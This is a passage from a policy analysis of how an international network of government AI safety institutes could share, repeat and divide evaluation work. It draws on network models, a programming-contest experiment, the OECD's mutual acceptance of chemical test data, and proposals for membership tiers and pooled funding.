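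The Network has some of the features that make it useful to have fewer links. It has ten members, an agent test may consist of only 200 attempts, and two elicitation methods may differ by only a few points. But when two methods are almost equally good, choosing the worse one does little harm. In Zollman's original example, it means one fewer success per thousand patients.

A better remedy than withholding results would be for institutes to share them all and ask one partner to keep testing a method that the others have dropped. The doctors in the model go wrong because they all stop testing the new drug. In a later version, by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, people sometimes try the option they think is worse. If they rarely do this, having fewer links still helps, but if they do it more often, the fully connected group does better. These differences are smaller when the better option is easier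 to recognise.

The three authors became more cautious between drafts. Their preprint, *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (2016), called reducing connections a "robustly poor recommendation". In the published article, they argue that the models give us less reason to worry about real research groups, since nobody knows which model settings match those groups. Zollman writes in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) that whether more connections are good or bad depends on the problem and the group.

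### Sharing conclusions without the evidence

What people share also matters. Zollman describes a game in which players guess whether a bag contains more red or more blue marbles. Players take turns drawing three marbles and announcing a guess. They hear the earlier guesses but never see one another's marbles.

Suppose the first player draws two red marbles and one blue, and says "red". The second draws two blue and one red. She knows that the first player saw at least two red marbles, so their six marbles are either evenly split or mostly red, and she also says "red". The third and fourth players each draw two blue and one red, reason similarly, and say "red" too. Together the four drew seven blue marbles and five red, so they would have guessed blue if they had shown one another their marbles.

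Zollman reports that groups in laboratory experiments largely behave like this, though some players trust their own draw, which helps later players. Institutes could make the same mistake if the first one announces that a model is safe and the others, with only weak evidence of their own, defer to it. Sharing test logs along with conclusions would reduce the risk. A second institute could also write down its own conclusion before reading the first one's.

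Well-connected members can also have too much influence. In another set of models, people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts, so they count some opinions several times. In two experiments, groups' estimates did lean towards the first guesses of the people with the most connections. The best-connected member of the Network is probably UK AISI, which coordinates it and supplies much of the software. Its influence may help on subjects where it is the most reliable member, such as cyber attacks, but the Network should give more weight to Kenya on how safeguards work in Kiswahili.

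### An experiment with unfinished solutions

Unlike simulated researchers, who follow fixed rules, real ones may work less hard if others can copy them. In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested this with 733 people who had signed up for a contest on TopCoder, a website for programmers. The task, which came from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that quickly and accurately identified the parts of many genetic sequences. Boudreau and Lakhani split the participants into three groups of nearly equal size and similar skill, and gave them two weeks.

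One group kept its solutions private until the end. Another could see the full code of every solution as soon as someone submitted it. The third worked privately for a week and then shared everything. All participants could submit as many attempts as they liked and get an automatic score. In the private group, the prizes went to the five best solutions each week. In the open group, half the money went to the best solutions and half to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

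| | Shared at the end | Shared from the second week | Shared immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a solution | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Solutions submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Times people opened others' code | 0 | 654 | 1,359 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score, out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

People put less effort into the contest when they had to share immediately. Fewer took part, and those who did reported working an average of 10 hours instead of 14.1, though only 60 per cent answered the question about hours. They submitted about three solutions each, compared with seven in the private group. They also made heavy use of one another's work, and 30 of the 33 active participants looked at others' code, opening about 34 solutions each.

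The open group tried 30 per cent fewer approaches but got the best result. Its participants concentrated on approaches that had already scored well and improved them together. Its median score was slightly lower than the private group's, but a better top score would suit institutes, which can all adopt the best method once somebody has found it.

It is hard to tell how much of the loss of variety came from copying and how much from lower effort. The open group made less than a third as many submissions, so it would probably have tried fewer approaches even without copying. Each rule was also tested on only one group, so an early lucky idea could have changed a whole group's result. The third group's results are somewhat reassuring, because they fell between those of the other two on every measure in the table except the median score. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that sharing early may not produce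 better solutions elsewhere. They consider the trade-offs between effort, reuse and variety the more general finding.

### What applies to government researchers

The fall in effort is probably the finding that applies least to government institutes. TopCoder's members were free to do something else, and prizes for the best solutions were smaller in the open group. Institute staff are paid whether or not a partner uses their work. They may still care about credit, because publications help their careers and visible achievements help an institute defend its budget. An institute that shares early would be wise to agree in advance how partners will acknowledge its work.

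The Human Genome Project shows that early sharing can work among publicly funded scientists. More than 1,000 researchers in at least 19 countries agreed to publish genetic sequences within 24 hours of finding them, in return for stable funding. They could still write conventional papers later. But they had largely agreed on what to produce, so they had less need for variety than researchers looking for a new way to test AI models.

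Institutes would probably converge on a few approaches too, because copying a promising method saves time and lowers the risk of failure, whatever the reward. Convergence may be more dangerous for institutes than for the programmers, who had an automatic score that showed which solutions were better. Institutes often lack a trustworthy way to tell whether one evaluation method is better than another, so they could all settle on a method because a respected partner used it first.

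Institutes may reuse less of each other's work than the programmers did, because the programmers were all working on the same problem and could open another person's code with one click. Institutes have to clear sensitive material before sharing it and then adapt what they receive. For research on new methods, they could try something like what the experiment's third group did by comparing plans at the start, working separately for a few weeks, and then exchanging results.

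### What to share and what to repeat

Institutes should share tools and plans by default. Most parts of a sandbox or a logging program don't need to be original as long as they work. Shared plans help partners avoid repeating work by accident or all taking the same approach, and no one is obliged to follow them.

Institutes should repeat a finding if an error in it would change what a government does. Good candidates include results close to a decision threshold and reassuring results about dangerous abilities, since a model may fail a badly set-up test even if it has the ability being tested. There is less need to repeat a positive result, because a model that retrieves a secret file without cheating has shown that it can. Suppose the Network's members carry out 100 projects a year at 12 staff-months each, and ten of these produce findings worth repeating. Repeating them at four staff-months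 each would add 40 staff-months, or about 3 per cent, to the total.

The second team should change whatever is most likely to have misled the first. For the test with 40 break-in tasks, a partner could write ten new tasks, do its own elicitation and use a different scorer. It could use the same sandbox unless there was reason to think the sandbox had affected the result. The partner should record its conclusion before seeing the first institute's score, and then the two should exchange logs. If the partner can make only one change and the first score was low, it should probably redo the elicitation.

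## How could the institutes divide the work, and what stops them?

Institutes that know one another's plans still have to decide who does what. Several think tanks made suggestions in autumn 2024, before the Network's first meeting in San Francisco. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a Microsoft-supported paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommended starting with a common research agenda. *Safer together*, a 2024 article by The Future Society on the OECD's AI website, discussed specialisation and mutual recognition, under which an institute accepts a partner's test results in place of its own. Araujo and colleagues also considered specialisation and suggested levels of membership. Adan and colleagues worked out the membership levels in more detail and proposed joint funding.

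| Arrangement | What it saves | What it requires | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of planned work | Projects that would repeat a partner's | Someone to keep the entries up to date | Adan and colleagues (clearing house); CSIS (common agenda) |
| Specialisation by topic | Building the same expertise several times | Confidence that the specialist will keep sharing | Araujo and colleagues; *Safer together* |
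| Mutual recognition | Repeated tests of the same model | Common methods and checks on the testers | *Safer together* |
| Membership tiers | Delays caused by fitting everything to the least secure member | Rules for who belongs in each tier | Araujo and colleagues; Adan and colleagues |
| Pooled funding | Separate payments for the same tools and meetings | A formula for contributions and someone to spend them | Adan and colleagues |

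### A register and a division of topics

A register of planned work, like the clearing house described earlier, requires the least from its members. If a member stops updating it, the others no longer know that member's plans but can continue their own work. A common agenda sets out what the Network wants to know but not who is working on each question. Institutes that share an agenda without dividing it may overlap more, as in the earlier example with 20 research problems. CSIS also advised members to do a good job on a few projects before trying to cooperate on everything.

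Specialisation could save much more, but it makes institutes depend on one another. Araujo and colleagues suggested that each country work on what matters most to it or what it already does well. Japan and the Netherlands, which are important in making computer chips, could study how governments might control access to the computing power that advanced AI needs. The UK and Canada, which have many AI experts, could concentrate on research, and the EU and Brazil on regulation. Smaller countries could share a regional institute. This would divide policy roles between countries but wouldn't settle which institute should test a new model for biological risks.

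*Safer together* gives the example of some institutes handling incidents while others run technical evaluations. They would then compete less for the same specialists. CSIS thought in 2024 that it was too early to assign fixed responsibilities, because most institutes were only months old. It expected the American, British and Singaporean institutes to do more at first, and members such as Kenya and Australia to contribute in narrower ways.

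The Network's joint projects have divided work in something like this way, with Singapore leading on languages and the UK on cyber security. But leading a joint project is a weak form of specialisation. Most of the saving would come from institutes giving up work in a field because a partner covers it, and it isn't clear that any institute has done this.

### Three institutes and three fields

Suppose institute A specialises in cyber security, B in biology and C in multilingual testing. Maintaining the tests, software and human baselines in one field takes 60 staff-months a year. Testing a new model in that field takes another two staff-months, and 12 important models come out each year. Each field therefore needs 60 + (12 × 2) = 84 staff-months a year. Specialists also spend 12 staff-months a year writing up results for their partners and reading what the partners send.

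| Arrangement | Each institute, in staff-months a year | All three |
|---|---|---|
| Every institute covers all three fields | 252 | 756 |
| Each covers one field and shares the results | 96 | 288 |
| Each covers one field and keeps a small team in another | 120 | 360 |

Splitting the fields frees 156 staff-months a year at each institute, or 13 full-time people. An institute with 20 or 30 specialists could use that time for research it could not otherwise attempt.

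Then B's government orders it to stop sharing. A and C have no biology tests of their own, and B hasn't published its questions because they are too dangerous. If hiring and vetting take six months and building the tests takes a year, 18 models will come out before A and C can test one for biological risks. B also loses the cyber and multilingual results, which gives it a reason to keep sharing, but its government may have given the order for reasons unrelated to testing.

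A second institute can reduce this risk by keeping a smaller team in the same field. In the example, A keeps two biologists, who together work 24 staff-months a year. They spend half their time maintaining a copy of B's tests and the other half repeating six of B's 12 evaluations, which also checks B's work. C does the same for cyber security and B for multilingual testing. The three institutes still use less than half the staff time they would need if each covered every field.

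If B now leaves, A's biologists can test nine of the 18 models instead of none, presumably beginning with the most capable. Whether this justifies the staff time depends on how likely B is to leave. If the chance is 10 per cent a year, A's team uses 24 staff-months a year to prevent an average of 0.9 missed tests, or about 27 staff-months per test. If the chance is 2 per cent, the figure rises to about 133. These figures leave out the value of the repeated evaluations in years when B stays, which may be reason enough to keep the team.

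Whether a second team is worthwhile depends on the field. Even 133 staff-months may be reasonable to avoid missing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but that would be a lot of time to spend testing how well a model refuses rude requests in Farsi. Institutes could therefore keep second teams in biology and cyber security and rely on one specialist for some of the language work.

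For this to work, A needs B's tests in advance. If B withholds its questions until the day it leaves, A will have two trained biologists but no test. So the institute with the smaller biology team has to be one that B's government trusts with dangerous material.

### How countries accept one another's chemical tests

Mutual recognition has a long history in chemical safety. The *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) legally requires members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to accept chemical safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed agreed methods and standards. A company that tests a pesticide in Germany can submit the same results in Canada.

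The agreed methods are more than 160 Test Guidelines, which range from tests of a substance's physical properties to tests of its effects on health and the environment. Countries add or revise guidelines almost every year. The standards are the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which cover how a laboratory should plan, carry out and record a study, and how it should store the records. One named director is responsible for each study, and people outside the study check that the laboratory follows the principles.

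Governments also have to know that laboratories follow these rules. According to the Government of Canada, the OECD decided in 1989 that members must inspect laboratories and audit their studies, and that members only have to accept data from countries that have set up authorities to do this. The OECD then checks the inspectors through on-site evaluations, which are described in its *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring*. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* explains that countries don't have to accept data from a country that has not passed its evaluation.

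A government that accepts a partner's data can still draw its own conclusion. Each government decides which data it requires and how to interpret them, so one could ban a pesticide and another approve it on the basis of the same study. This probably makes the system easier for governments to accept, because they save the cost of testing and still make the decision themselves.

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* put the net saving at about €309 million a year in 2019. The OECD had surveyed governments and companies the year before. Most of the total comes from pesticides, and the calculation is simple. Companies introduce about 11 new pesticides a year, testing each one costs about €21.5 million, and companies sell them in an average of 3.5 regions. Testing them all once costs:

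11 × €21.5 million = €236.5 million

Without the agreement, the OECD assumed, companies would have to repeat 35 per cent of the tests in each of the other 2.5 regions. The agreement therefore saves:

2.5 × 0.35 × €236.5 million ≈ €207 million

Similar sums for other chemicals, together with savings from common paperwork formats, bring the total to about €318 million. The OECD then subtracted €8.4 million for its own staff and delegates' time and travel. Its website now gives a figure of around €410 million a year.

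The 35 per cent figure came from asking companies what would happen without a system that had existed for decades. If the true share were half as large, the saving on pesticides would also halve. The OECD considers its estimate conservative, because a country would be unlikely to accept as much as 65 per cent of tests done by methods different from its own. But the OECD's costs leave out national inspectors and the laboratories' own quality checks. The estimated savings are about 38 times the costs it counted, so the agreement probably still saves money, though perhaps less than the headline figure.

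Nearly all the savings go to companies. The closest parallel to an institute's work is a government's review of a company's file on a new pesticide, which takes about 1.95 years of one person's time. Starting from another government's report in the common format saves 1.02 years, just over half. Across all the governments, this is worth only €2.2 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the total savings, but halving the work would make a large difference to a small team of reviewers.

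### What AI testing lacks

AI institutes have few of the conditions that make the chemicals agreement work.

| Chemical safety tests | Tests of AI models |
|---|---|
| More than 160 agreed methods | One best practice document, on ready-made automated tests |
| A sample of a substance has the same properties in every laboratory | A model's performance can change with the host, the version and the tools |
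| A laboratory can publish its method without spoiling the test | Published questions can get into training data |
| Inspectors check laboratories, and the OECD checks inspectors | No common system for inspecting testers |
| A legal duty to accept data | A voluntary commitment to share "as appropriate" |
| Companies must supply test data before selling many products | Most institutes cannot demand a test |

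Some of these gaps look easier to close than others. An institute could let a partner audit a sample of its logs, much as inspectors audit laboratory studies, and Inspect already records runs in a common format. Agreeing on methods will take longer, particularly for agents, which the Network's guidance does not yet cover. Changes in the models may be the hardest problem, because a method that works this year may miss what next year's models can do.

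Institutes could still recognise one another's results for one narrow kind of test. The OECD's formula gives a rough idea of the saving. Suppose that ten institutes want the same test of 12 models a year, at two staff-months per model, and that without an agreement each of the other nine would repeat 35 per cent of the first institute's work. Recognition would save 9 × 0.35 × 24, or about 76 staff-months a year. If each institute is inspected every two years and an inspection takes six staff-months, inspections would take 30 staff-months a year, leaving a net saving of about 46. With only three institutes, the net saving would be about 8.

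Inspections would become more useful as members added more kinds of test, since one visit could cover several. The institutes might also make recognition acceptable by following the chemicals agreement. Each institute would accept a partner's logs and scores but decide for itself whether the model was dangerous, and it could still repeat a test before an important decision.

### Membership tiers and pooled money

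Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers. Core members, governments with established institutes, would vote, lead working groups and see everything that members share, so they would need strong cyber security. Associate members, governments that have only begun to work on AI safety, could join working groups and see some of the shared material, but not vote. Observers, such as universities, companies and international organisations, would contribute to particular projects. The proposal would also let China take part as an associate, or through individual scientists, without giving it the most sensitive material.

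Tiers would speed up sharing if they spared institutes a separate decision about every partner and every document. Araujo and colleagues described a slightly different arrangement, in which core members would see most of the information but accept limits on what they could do. A core member might, for example, promise not to use shared results to penalise a company. Members outside the core would see less information but face fewer limits.

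CSIS wanted members' influence to depend on how much money, time and expertise they contribute. It expected the US and UK to lead on this basis, and argued that the US should earn leadership by committing resources rather than insist on it. The gap between the two countries' budgets has since made US leadership harder to justify on money, so the US would have to rely more on its expertise and its closeness to the main developers.

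A lower tier may also be hard to leave, because an associate member that never sees a detailed evaluation method will struggle to learn how to use one. Under the chemicals agreement, a country outside the OECD first joins provisionally and becomes a full participant once its inspection programme passes an evaluation, according to the OECD. The Network could similarly promote an associate that passed a security review and reproduced a partner's test result.

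Pooled funding would help members with little money to take part. Adan and colleagues suggested using it for a small secretariat and for working groups. Governments could contribute voluntarily at first and later according to a formula, such as one based on the size of their economies. If contributions were proportional to economic size, the US would pay roughly eight times as much as the UK, even though US CAISI's budget is about an eighth of UK AISI's. If each institute gave 1 per cent of its own budget, the UK would pay £600,000, the US $100,000 and Canada C$100,000.

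*Safer together* compares three options for who would run the secretariat. Rotating it among countries would spread influence, but each new host may change the priorities. Keeping it permanently in one country would be more stable but may allow that country to dominate. The OECD or the UN would be more neutral, though probably slower. For now, the UK does much of the secretariat's work as Network Coordinator, and its partners depend on its willingness to continue.

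### Signed intentions and delivered work

Governments announce cooperation more often than they report what came of it.

| Partners | Signed or announced | Delivered so far |
|---|---|---|
| UK and US | Memorandum on close cooperation, April 2024 | Complementary tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet; joint assessment of Kimi K3 |
| UK and Canada | Secondments and shared computing, May 2024; C$1 million for alignment research, July 2025 | Joint tests in several languages |
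| Australia and Canada | Joint leadership of the Network's work on AI-generated content | A published research agenda |
| UK and Germany | Joint statement on AI | Early contact between the institutes |

In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the UK and Canada agreed to make it easier for staff to work at each other's institutes and to share computing power. The UK also promised the Canadian institute a share of its priority access to the AI Research Resource, a publicly funded computing facility, for their joint research. The two countries planned to work towards a more detailed memorandum.

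The 2025 briefing by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists the joint tests, the C$1 million partnership and a Network meeting that Canada hosted in Vancouver, where members made decisions about priorities and governance. It does not list the promised secondments and shared computing. They may have happened anyway, since a briefing for a minister leaves out a lot, but the promise alone doesn't show that they did.

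Secondments could be especially useful to a small institute. A Canadian tester who spent six months at UK AISI would learn how its staff choose tasks and notice faulty results, skills that are hard to write down. The home institute would lose half a year of that person's work, so the secondment would be worthwhile only if the tester returned and stayed long enough to use and pass on what they had learned.

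The UK also has an agreement with Australia. A good way to judge this and the other agreements would be to count the people exchanged, the computing hours used and the tests that one institute dropped because the other had done them, since the number of signatures is a poor measure of the work saved.

The Alignment Project, which UK AISI leads, is the nearest thing to pooled funding. It combines £27 million from public and private funders for alignment research. The Canadian partnership has the same purpose. Its C$1 million, if included in the total, is about 2 per cent of it, so a small institute can apparently join without paying an equal share. With a common fund, governments don't each have to run their own competition for the same researchers. But the money supports outside research, so it does little to stop institutes from repeating one another's evaluations.

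### Unequal access and the EU's legal powers

An institute can take charge of a field only if it can test the relevant models. UK AISI was the only body outside the US that Anthropic allowed to assess Claude Mythos, which the company considered too dangerous to release, according to an opinion article published by CEPA, another Washington think tank. UK AISI published its evaluation within a week. The writer, whose fellowship Google sponsored, concludes that London is the best place for independent testing. An institute without such access could have excellent biology expertise and still be unable to assess a new model before its release.

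Institutes that trust each other could get around this by having the specialist write the test and a partner with access run it and return the scores. The developer would have to agree, and the specialist would have to give the partner its questions. The partner would also need time for the runs, so a country with access would become a bottleneck for everyone else.

Adan and colleagues advised against seeking early access for the whole Network. The information is sensitive, and companies probably prefer to choose which governments they deal with. Companies also have offices in the US and UK, whose governments can press them to cooperate, while the Network has no comparable leverage.

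The EU AI Office makes companies more cautious because it can enforce the law. Suppose a developer voluntarily lets UK AISI test a model, and UK AISI tells all its partners about a weak safeguard. The EU AI Office might then open an investigation, and the developer could reasonably decide to show UK AISI less next time. Araujo and colleagues raised the same difficulty when they asked how information would flow between a research institute and one inside a regulator.

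Institutes could respond by sharing methods with the EU AI Office but asking the developer before sharing results about a named model. The Office would lose less from this than most members would, since it can use its own legal powers to get information from developers. This arrangement may not be enough if a weakness is urgent, so institutes should agree in advance which dangers they will report to every partner, whatever the developer wants.

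### Security rules and different priorities

Some obstacles are legal. CSIS noted that institutes may not be allowed to share sensitive information about models, and government secrecy rules apply to some tests of weapons knowledge. These rules most affect biology and cyber security, where dividing the work would save the most expert time. They matter much less for a register of ordinary projects or for testing in several languages.

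Governments also want different things from their institutes. France has put more weight on innovation, and the US and UK on national security. If all ten members must agree, they may settle on a project that is uncontroversial but not much needed by any of them. Adan and colleagues suggested working groups, so that three or four members with a common interest could go ahead without the others. Some groups would last for only one project, which would make it easier to try out a new partner. But members without staff to spare would miss the groups, and the Network would become less useful to those that need the most help.

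### The US position

NIST said in its February 2026 notice that US CAISI takes part in the Network to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It added that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" and for methods based on high-quality measurement science.

Partners need not read this as hostile, because every government expects its institute to serve national interests, even if most say so less plainly. The US has a particular stake in common methods because institutes will mostly apply them to American companies' models. CSIS made this argument in 2024, under the previous administration, and added that the Network gave the US a direct way to discuss safety practices with the EU AI Office. The US has also contributed to the Network by hosting two of its meetings and supplying draft guidance.

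Advocating for national interests becomes a problem for partners when those interests conflict with sharing. A finding that an American model has weak safeguards could help ten governments protect themselves but could also embarrass a leading American company. A partner can't be sure whether US CAISI would share such a finding, or whether the White House would leave that decision to the institute.

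The relationship between UK AISI and the US government seems strained but still active. In autumn 2026, the White House reportedly wanted to review new models before British testers saw them, but by October UK AISI was testing the latest ones and working with the US government, according to Britain's AI minister. The CEPA article quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up UK AISI, as calling the partnership "very robust", and attributes its strength to the two countries' intelligence ties. Bradley is not a neutral witness, but those ties are much older than the institutes and have survived many changes of government.

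### Depending on a partner

*Safer together* warned in 2024 that relying too heavily on partners in critical areas could be very damaging if political changes ended the cooperation. Since then, the Trump administration has given the US institute a different mission. If a government had closed its biology team in 2024 to rely on American results, it could now be less sure of getting them. The same could happen with any partner, including the UK, whose institute depends on ministers' support.

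A partner that stays in the arrangement can still cause problems by delivering late. If B in the earlier example delivered its biology results three months late, A and C would learn about a dangerous model long after the public had begun to use it. They would also find it harder to decide when to rebuild their own tests, because B might deliver the next results on time.

Written terms could reduce the damage. B might promise six months' notice and give A and C sealed copies of its tests, which they would open only if B left. A and C could hire and vet their biologists during the notice period. If adapting the tests took three months, about three models would go untested instead of 18. But a government willing to end the cooperation may also ignore the notice period, so A would still be wise to keep its two biologists.
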